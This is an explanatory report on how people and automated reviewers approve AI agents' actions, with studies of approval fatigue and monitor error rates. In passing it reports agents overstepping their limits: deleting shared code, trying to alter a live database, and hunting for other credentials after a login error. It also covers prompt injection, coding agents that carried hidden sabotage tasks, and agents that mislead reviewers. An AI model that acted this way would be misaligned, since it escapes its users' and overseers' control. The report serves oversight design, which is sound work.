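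Agents that write code need checks on each action, because one script can take many actions and an employee who approves the script approves all of them. OpenAI advises developers to enforce permissions inside the functions that a script can call. If the refund function contains the $100 check, the check runs on every refund, even when one script calls the function fifty times.

Written instructions are still useful for problems that nobody foresaw. They can tell the agent to stop when it is unsure, which Safin and Balta call escalation. For example, the model might notice that the customer's photo shows a different coat, which a rule about amounts won't catch. The shop can let the model ask more questions than the rules require, but not fewer.

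### How current products ask

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, set a pattern in January 2025 that later products have partly kept. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator asked for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. It refused some tasks, including bank transactions and stock trades. On some sites, such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page.

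Without these safeguards, the model made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, and even when it asks, the user still has to notice the mistake.

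Operator later became part of ChatGPT agent, which ChatGPT Work has since replaced, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the current rules. Users choose whether the agent asks before visiting any new website, asks only when a site seems unsafe, or never asks. OpenAI doesn't recommend the last option. Payments and bookings need separate confirmation, even on a site the agent has permission to visit. When a site requires a login, the agent pauses while the user enters the password in a form that the model can't see.

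The cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer, and waits when it needs an answer. Unlike in watch mode, the user doesn't have to watch the screen, but a mistake the browser makes between questions might go unnoticed.

OpenAI tells developers who build their own agents when a person must take part. The user must personally complete the last step of a password change. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment. For logging in to a site or uploading a file, permission in the user's original request is enough. By this standard, even the $64 refund needs confirmation. The shop doesn't follow this advice because its manager has accepted the risk of small refunds in advance. That is defensible only if something else limits the losses.

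Amazon's Bedrock, a service for building agents, gives developers two ways to involve the user before an agent acts. AWS News' *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* (2025) describes "user confirmation", which asks for a yes or no before an action runs, and "return of control", which also lets the user change the details. If the agent in its example, which books time off, proposes the wrong week, an employee with only a yes-or-no prompt has to refuse and start again, but with return of control the employee can correct the dates. Return of control takes more work for the developer, because Bedrock hands the proposed action to the developer's own application instead of running it, as AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* explains.

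AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. This works only if the confirmation request shows whatever the attacker changed, because an employee who sees only "Send the reply?" can't tell that the address is wrong.

LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call. Editing saves time when the agent has the right customer but the wrong amount. The program should recheck the edited call against the rules, because otherwise an employee authorized to approve $180 could change the amount to $1,800. The log should keep both the original and edited calls, because the corrections show what the agent tends to get wrong.

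Coding agents let users choose how often the agent asks for approval. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. In plan mode, it studies the code and proposes changes, but makes none until the user accepts the plan. A bypass setting turns off all the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the bypass unsafe in most situations and describes incidents from the company's own use of agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another tried to alter a live database. Manual approval lets a person stop such actions, but constant prompts lead to approval fatigue. In auto mode, a model reviews the actions instead.

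Users can also reduce the number of approval prompts by giving standing permission for some commands. Permission to run a tool that tidies code layout is fairly harmless. Permission to run any Python program is much broader, because the agent could write a program that does almost anything the user's account can do. OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes a similar "Always allow" option for the desktop apps that Codex may operate. Someone should review these permissions regularly, since people grant them to save a click and then forget them.

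### Limits that replace questions

An agent that can do less harm needs fewer approvals. The usual starting point is least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task requires. Safin and Balta also recommend restricting which values a tool will accept, and building this check into the tool so that it doesn't depend on the model. The shop's refund tool could accept only an order number and an amount, and always pay the card the customer used. An attacker who took over the agent could then trigger wrong refunds but couldn't send the money to a new account. This restriction needs employees' attention only when a customer's card has expired and someone has to arrange the refund by hand.

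The shop should also keep spare passwords out of the agent's reach. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and, without asking, began searching files for other credentials.

A spending cap limits losses even when nobody can tell which payments are wrong. If unsupervised refunds stop at $2,000 a day, an agent that misreads the policy overnight can't lose more than that before someone arrives in the morning. The cap applies to valid refunds too, so it may hold up hundreds of them after Christmas. The manager should decide beforehand who may raise the cap.

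Credentials, the digital keys that let software into an account, can be short-lived. A key that works for only ten minutes and one order is of little use to a thief. Short-lived credentials would also have helped in the cyber agencies' scenario, where the agent kept relying on permissions it had received at start-up. Bengio and colleagues describe an "on-behalf-of" arrangement in which the agent carries proof of who authorised it and for what. The agent remains identifiable as an agent, so the payment record doesn't suggest that an employee made the refund personally.

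Short-lived keys take more work to issue and renew, and they can expire while a request is waiting for approval. The shop can avoid that expiry by issuing the key for a large refund only after an employee has approved the refund.

A sandbox suits agents that write code or work on files. Anthropic considers its own sandbox safe but laborious, because each new capability has to be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A refund agent can't do its job in a completely closed sandbox because it has to send real payments, but the shop can test it in one with a simulated payment system.

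A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. If the manager expects about twenty refunds and the dry run lists 212, the manager can see that something has gone wrong before any money moves. However, the orders may change before the real run, and some outside services offer no trial mode. A rehearsal may also test less than it seems to. In OpenAI's rehearsal, developers fill in and approve a fictional booking, but the choices are scripted, so it tests the software around the model, not the model's judgement.

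Some actions can also be made easier to undo. The agent can create a draft that a separate step makes final, which Safin and Balta call write staging. The shop could hold every small refund for an hour, during which an employee can cancel it. Customers would get their money slightly later, and the delay would help only if someone checked the pending refunds. Programmers get a similar benefit from version control, which keeps earlier versions of their files. Claude Code's auto mode relies on version control when allowing edits inside a project without reviewing each one.

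### What the person approves

If the agent has forty refund claims to handle, an employee could approve its plan, each refund, a finished batch before payment, or only the result.

| What the employee approves | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The agent intends to reject every claim without a photo | It later pays the wrong customer |
| Each action | The amount or the customer is wrong | The agent misreads a clause the same way forty times, and each refund looks reasonable |
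| A batch of prepared refunds | One customer appears five times, or the total is far too high | One wrong amount among forty rows, or a valid claim that the agent left out |
| Only the result | Three payments failed | The agent opened records it didn't need, and any wrong payment has already gone out |

Approving a plan takes little time and can prevent the most wasted work. Safin and Balta describe a tool that matches projects with public funding. Before it searches, applicants check the amount, location and type of project that the tool extracted from their description. Correcting a wrong location takes seconds at that point, but after the search the applicant would have to work out why the results seemed odd. An approved plan only describes what the agent intends to do, so the $100 limit still has to apply to each payment the agent makes.

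Approving each payment separately suits a few large payments. Approving many small ones in a batch interrupts people less often and makes patterns visible. OpenAI allows one confirmation for several risky actions if they are imminent and well defined, but not for unclear future steps. One confirmation could therefore cover "pay these twelve refunds" but not "pay refunds as they come in". The employee should be able to remove one refund from the batch without rejecting the rest, and the program should list unusual claims first.

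Someone who reviews only the result should check the payment system, because the agent may report forty refunds when three failed. This is one reason OpenAI recommends checking the actual outcome as well as the model's final answer. Reviewing only the result suits small refunds, where a mistake found late does the shop little harm.

### The refund agent's permission table

With these limits in place, the shop can turn its list of actions into settings for each tool. The amounts are examples.

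| Tool | Limit built into the tool | Before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the returns policy | Cannot edit it | Allow |
| Look up an order | Only orders with an open claim | Allow and log |
| Refund up to $100 in total per order | Pays only the original card, never more than the order cost | Allow and log, until the day's total reaches $2,000 |
| Refund that takes an order above $100 | The same, with a payment key issued only after approval | Ask a support employee, or the manager above $500 |
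| Refuse a refund | Creates only a draft | Ask a support employee |
| Send a reply | Only to the address on the order | Allow delivery dates copied from the order, but ask if the reply promises money |
| Change the size chart | Creates only a draft | Ask the manager |
| Export the customer list | The agent has no such tool | Never |

The program refuses any call that isn't in the table. When the day's total reaches $2,000, further small refunds wait for an employee.

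### Two prompts for the same payment

The $180 refund is a mistake. The customer complained about the zip once before, and the shop sent a replacement coat on 28 November. The agent missed this when it handled the second complaint. The employee might see this approval prompt:

> The agent wants to use the refund tool. Continue?
>
> **Yes** · **Always allow** · **No**

Nothing here shows that the payment is wrong. To find out, the employee would have to open the order, and someone with thirty prompts to answer may well press "Yes". "Always allow" would be worse, since it could remove the check from every later refund. This prompt gives the employee a better chance:

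> **Refund $180.00 to Ana Ruiz, Visa ending 4417?**
>
> Order 20931: winter coat, $180.00, delivered 14 November
>
> **Earlier compensation: replacement coat sent 28 November**
>
> Customer's reason: broken zip, claim received 2 December
>
> Not confirmed: whether either coat has come back
>
> Why you are seeing this: the refund is above $100
>
> Risk: the shop cannot recall the money once it is sent
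>
> **Pay $180** · **Change amount** · **Don't pay** · **Pass to manager**

OpenAI asks for confirmations that explain the action, the risk and how the agent will carry it out. For a payment, that means at least the exact amount and the recipient. The line about the replacement stops this mistake, and it appears because the program takes the facts directly from the order record. The agent had already overlooked the replacement, so it would probably have left it out of a summary it wrote itself. The agent's own explanation can be useful, but the screen should label it as the agent's and keep it separate from the record.

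The approval prompt also has to identify the exact target. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. A prompt that showed only "Cancel the job?" would not have revealed that risk. In the shop, two customers called Ana Ruiz could cause the same confusion, so the prompt includes the order number and the last digits of the card number.

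The employee presses "Don't pay" and notes that the shop has already sent a replacement. This stops the payment but doesn't yet refuse the customer's claim, because the replacement might also have a broken zip. The agent receives the note and drafts a reply asking which coat the complaint is about. If the answer leads to a refusal, an employee has to approve the refusal too.

### When nobody answers

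If the request arrives at eleven at night and nobody answers, the shop's program shouldn't treat silence as consent. OpenAI's sample code for approving scripts treats anything other than "yes" as a refusal. The shop should likewise withhold the payment, but it should leave the claim open rather than reject it, because the claim may be valid.

The agent saves the request and moves on to other claims. It sends the customer a fixed message that the manager approved in advance, saying that an employee will look at the claim in the morning. If the first employee hasn't answered two hours after opening time, the program sends the request to a second, and then to the manager if neither has answered by midday. The request expires after a day. The agent then has to prepare a new one from the current order record, since an approval based on yesterday's facts could result in someone being paid twice.

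Some runs have no person to ask. When Claude Code's auto mode runs without a user interface, it ends the run after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. A shop could set a similar limit at night, so that an agent whose calls keep failing stops instead of looking for another way to pay.

The shop should also count how many requests expire. If some expire every week, the agent is sending more requests than the staff can answer, and customers are waiting longer for their money. The manager can then add staff, or raise the $100 limit or improve the tool limits so that fewer refunds need approval. Employees could also clear the queue by spending less time on each request, but their approvals would be a weaker check.

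## How well people catch an agent's mistakes

An approval prompt prevents a loss only if the person answering it notices that something is wrong. The refund shop calculation in an earlier section used two catch rates, a guess of 0.8 and a rate of 0.136 from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

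About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the study while announcing that new sessions on several plans would no longer ask for each approval. The vendor recorded the answers, but the only account of the study is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It is also unclear how many testers write code for a living. They are "paid professional testers" in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in a chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison, an independent programmer, finds it easy to believe that people who confirm actions every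 few steps stop reading them.

The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so approving everything may have seemed harmless. But people who know someone is evaluating them are often more careful than usual. The study can't show which effect was stronger.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and the fall between them may not be due to fatigue. Testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have approved prompts quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the late group or whether the timing of the command was random.

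Finally, all the prompts came from coding work. A line of shell code is harder to read than "Refund $180.00 to Ana Ruiz", so 13.6% is a poor forecast for refunds, and the shop's employees may do much better. Such a low figure is still a good reason not to assume a catch rate of 0.8 without testing it.

### What approval rates reveal

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Rates this high could come from careless reviewing, or from perfect reviewing if nearly all the requests were acceptable.

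An approval rate doesn't show how well someone catches mistakes unless you also know which requests were wrong. Suppose an employee answers 1,000 approval prompts, 30 of them for wrong refunds. If she checks everything and refuses exactly those 30, she approves 97%. A colleague who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the wrong refunds. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but still thinks the approval rate among users is high enough to suggest that many click by reflex. The rise from 93% to 97% could equally mean that the agent proposed fewer bad actions.

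Users' settings are a clearer sign that many don't want to be asked for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands. Anthropic puts permissions for any command at 5%, and permissions for general-purpose programs such as Python, which are nearly as broad, at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. Some of these users may have been working in a sandbox, where switching them off is reasonable.

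The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. The user is also the best judge of whether a plan matches what they wanted.

However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind. The 39% is therefore some evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in one. Approving a plan can also give people a false sense of security. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. For the shop, the plan is therefore a good place to ask the manager about goals and priorities,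 as long as the checks on individual payments remain.

### Experiments with other agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

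In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the supplied checks, but it was often the wrong check. In one task, the agent's code for a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at it without realising what it meant.

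Failures that participants could see made them more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

A detailed record of an agent's steps may not help people much in catching its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent, each with 12 technology company employees. In the first, the agent was asked to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had estimated a child's price that it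 couldn't find, and only three of the users noticed.

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. For the third, the researchers built a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 on the old screen. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly, up from 73%, but with 12 people that difference is too small to mean much. Their average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect that a row of green ticks contributed to this. In the shop's approval prompt, the line about what nobody has confirmed may therefore be more useful than a list of completed checks.

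Oversight looked more useful in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested 22 people on mock websites with manipulative designs. Each person completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. They could skip a recording if they disagreed with the agent. People overseeing Operator did better than people working alone on ten of the sixteen designs, equally well on four and worse on two. On a site with a pre-ticked box for sharing data, 80% of those watching Operator avoided the trap, compared with 33% of those working alone.

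Participants often succeeded by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. That is a sensible habit, but stopping had no downside for them in the study. Operator may also have helped, since it paused for confirmation on its own at five of the designs. Watching Operator narrowed people's attention to whatever it had selected. One participant said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones."

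People blocked 59.6% of the agent actions that went beyond the user's request in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), the most encouraging figure for individual approvals. The 34 participants, all from outside the software industry, approved or denied each of the 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

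Yan's prompts were in plain language, and the study took about eleven minutes. More than a third of the actions were also improper, so participants had more reason to stay alert than someone checking a shop's refunds when only one in 200 is wrong. A user might also welcome a few of the actions. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

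Another 35 people first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They blocked only 40% of the improper actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the improper actions the agent asked about. The assignment to this group wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited extra people for it later. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that users will protect themselves better if they write the rules.

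Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to notice. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 107 developers worked with coding agents that had a hidden harmful task. Some developers also had a second model that monitored the agent and gave security warnings. Of those without the monitor, 94% failed to catch the sabotage, according to RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*.

### Why people miss what is in front of them

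Automation bias is one reason people miss an agent's mistakes. A machine's suggestion gives people an answer before they have formed their own, and if it is plausible, they see no reason to keep looking. The participants who trusted Magentic-UI because its process seemed sensible had evidence to examine, but they judged whether its account seemed plausible and didn't check each step.

People develop approval fatigue through repetition. Most requests are harmless, so pressing "Yes" is nearly always right and reading every line mostly wastes time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every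 ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

Fatigue doesn't affect every request equally. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. But users can recognize a dangerous request only if the prompt shows the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, with some overlap, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

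Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people check an agent's actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents and 43% among those who hadn't. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents.

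Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code, however, were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This finding relies on developers' own accounts of their habits, and it doesn't show that inspecting changes causes the extra care. It does fit the idea that reviewers need something concrete to check.

People also lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what it implies. Suppose an employee answers the refund agent's prompts between phone calls. Each request makes sense by itself, but she doesn't know that the agent has already refused this customer twice or that the courier's records have been wrong all morning. She would know both if she had handled the claims herself.

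Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of automation" in 1983. When a machine takes over routine work, its operator supervises instead of doing the work. If the machine then fails, the operator has to intervene with less practice and less familiarity with the current situation. As the machine improves, the operator gets to practise less often.

When the shop's employees handled every refund, they learned which couriers' delivery photos were unreliable. With the agent, they see only the larger or stranger claims, and a new employee may never learn what an ordinary claim looks like. Even so, fewer errors can get through with a better agent. If an agent makes 50 errors and employees catch 60%, 20 get through. If a better agent makes five and employees catch only 10%, four or five get through. But those may be the unusual cases that the shop was relying on a person to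 catch.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the work that a good overseer needs. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on approvals as a sign of success, approvals from tired people could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would make further careless approvals more likely, even if no developer intended it.

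Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising actions in the middle of an agent's plan is different from judging the documents a search engine returns. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may be more able to adapt. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions did. Some of that gain may come from practice with the tasks, and most workplaces don't tell people which errors they missed.

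Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and records necessary but not sufficient. They point out that explanations can be wrong or increase unjustified trust, and that no screen design relieves an employee's fatigue. The Magentic-UI study supports the point about trust, since its improved screen made people more confident when they missed errors.

The third objection is that developers will align AI systems so well with human wishes that oversight becomes unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and that the usual training methods rely on human preferences. People tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers, including ones that make them less sceptical.

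The overall claim is more convincing over a single session than over months or years. Several studies suggest that attention weakens within a session, though the steepest fall, in Anthropic's experiment, may partly reflect differences between testers. The longer-term evidence is much more indirect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reviews other research and contains no experiment of its own. Much of that research is about older automation or essay writing with chatbots, or relies on people's reports about themselves. Passi, one of the paper's three authors, also co-wrote the interview study it uses to support several claims about developers.

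Lasting harm would most plausibly come from people losing skills. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an Anthropic study in which software engineers learned a new code library. Engineers who used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, although those who asked it questions generally did better than those who just had it write code. Skill also matters for oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

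None of these studies followed the same reviewers for months to see whether their catch rates fell. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success at fixing defects, but their sample of 36 people was too small to rule one out. It is therefore reasonable to worry that overseeing agents makes people lastingly worse at catching mistakes, but this has not been tested directly. An organisation can prepare for it cheaply by having employees handle some cases without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend anyway.

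### Testing the shop's own reviewers

The most direct test is to plant known errors among the approval requests. The shop's program could show a real, valid refund request with one fact changed, for example by substituting another customer's card or adding a replacement that the shop never sent. If the employee approves it, the program issues no refund, reveals the test and returns the real request to the queue. A colleague should check each example beforehand to confirm that someone who reads the screen properly can find the error.

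Suppose employees stop 24 of 40 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. That range is still far better than a guess. In the earlier calculation for the European branch, it would put the approval limit between about €135 and €225.

Planted errors have to be rare, or they will change the catch rate they are meant to measure. If one refund in 200 is wrong, 1,000 requests contain about five real errors, and adding 40 would make errors nine times as common. Planting two a week would disturb the work less but take nearly five months to reach 40. The shop should place some early and some late in a shift, and avoid planting two close together, since the first may briefly make the employee more alert. It also needs to count how many valid refunds employees refuse, because someone who refuses everything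 would catch every planted error.

Between tests, the shop can watch for other signs that attention is slipping. Each has an innocent explanation that someone should rule out first.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors stopped | Employees stop fewer late in a shift | The late examples were harder |
| Review time | A $480 claim with three earlier complaints takes no longer than a simple $110 claim | The screen puts the decisive fact at the top |
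| Refusal rate | It falls during long shifts or as claims get more complicated | The agent made fewer errors in those cases |
| Requests for more information | Employees stop opening the order record for large or odd claims | The prompt now includes what they used to look up |

An audit of approved refunds can help explain the fall in refusals in the third row. If the auditor also finds fewer wrong refunds, the agent has probably improved. If the auditor finds as many as before, employees are probably letting more through.

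Review time is also an imperfect guide to whether people catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Clicks and typing are a worse guide, because participants who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing.

The same study found that asking employees how confident they are would be of little use. It would be better to ask whether they checked this case more or less thoroughly than usual. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking as more thorough for the one they caught, by almost one point on a five-point scale.

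If the results get worse during a shift, the shop can limit how many prompts one person answers before a break or a change of task. It could start a trial with Anthropic's figure of 50 prompts, but the right number for refunds could be quite different. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest sharing long or high-stakes work between several people. Whoever takes over has to learn what happened earlier, so the shop needs a short handover note.

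As with drafts, nobody who gains from approving requests should review them. A manager who chose the agent also has a reason to report that reviews are going well, so someone else should plant the errors and grade the results. In a small shop, that could be the accountant who already audits last month's refunds.

All this measurement is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could later use it to judge employees' performance. It can also distort the behaviour it measures. If the shop rewards longer reviews, people will leave requests open while they do something else, and if it rewards refusals, they will refuse valid refunds.

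The shop should tell employees in advance that it plants errors and what it records, and keep the results out of pay decisions. Reporting only team totals protects people further, but makes it harder to see who needs a rest or more training. With only three approvers, everyone will soon know who missed what, so the test depends on employees trusting the manager not to hold a miss against them.

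## Software that approves actions in a person's place

If people stop reading approval prompts, a company can hand most of the approvals to an automated reviewer, a model or program that allows or blocks an agent's actions in a person's place. The $100 check in the refund shop's payment software is a very simple reviewer, since it only compares two numbers. A coding agent needs a more flexible one, because whether it may delete a folder depends on what the user asked for, what the folder contains and who else uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use a second language model to judge their coding agents' riskier actions.

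### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, an action goes through up to three steps and stops at the first one that settles it.

The program first applies fixed rules. Users can list actions that always run, never run or always need a person's decision. A built-in allow list covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files. Auto mode suspends broad standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review. Narrow permissions still apply.

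In the second step, the program allows any edit to a file inside the project folder, except for a few protected files such as Claude Code's own settings, so routine coding doesn't have to wait for a review.

Everything else goes to the reviewing model, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The model first does a fast check, in which it answers only "yes" or "no" and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the action passes, it runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and that decision is final. Most actions pass the fast check, which keeps the cost down.

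The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewing model to make a bad decision, and the results because an attacker could hide instructions in them. A separate filter scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious content. The drawback is that the reviewing model lacks some information. For example, when a user tells an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picks one, the reviewing model may be unable to tell whose job it is.

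Auto mode launched with more than twenty default rules against actions such as deleting stored data in bulk, sending internal data outside the company and switching off logs. The model's instructions also distinguish a user's goal from permission for a particular step. For example, a request to clean up branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

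When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to answer approval prompts again. Users can't change these thresholds. When auto mode launched, a run with no user available to answer prompts ended at this point. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, such a run now continues without the blocked action, so a company that wants it to stop has to arrange that itself.

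### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent needs to do something outside it, such as reach the network or change a file elsewhere, a second agent decides in the user's place whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three, which reduced the interruptions from 720 to three. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how much the sandbox already allows.

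This reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it might be able to find out who owns the job. However, text from a hostile web page can also reach it, a risk Anthropic chose to avoid.

Auto-review interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can authorise one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

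In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled it. An agent hiding its intentions could also make a request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

### What the first error rates mean in practice

Anthropic published auto mode's error rates in March 2026. Among 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' work, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. To measure misses, Anthropic collected 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode let through 17% of the 52, or about nine. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

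Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If these rates apply, auto mode blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%) and eight or nine of the dangerous ones. It misses the other one or two (17%).

Only about one in six blocked actions is dangerous. A person who had to review every block would see mostly false alarms and might soon approve the actions by habit. Auto mode avoids this by letting the agent try another approach first, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

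Adding the slower check reduces false alarms but lets more overreaching actions through. The fast check alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. In the example, using only the fast check would stop about one more dangerous action but raise roughly 850 false alarms instead of 40.

Whether one or two misses are acceptable depends partly on what auto mode replaces. Without review, all ten dangerous actions would go ahead. Someone who read every request carefully might stop more of them than auto mode does, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for them.

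In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned overwriting the existing history. Anthropic has tried to correct this through the model's instructions but hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

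### Auto mode compared with people

In the August 2026 tester study, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Auto mode's block rate also stayed the same regardless of session length. This is strong evidence that software can outperform inattentive people when a command is clearly dangerous. Real overreach is often harder to recognise, because the command may be fine in itself and wrong only for this user or folder.

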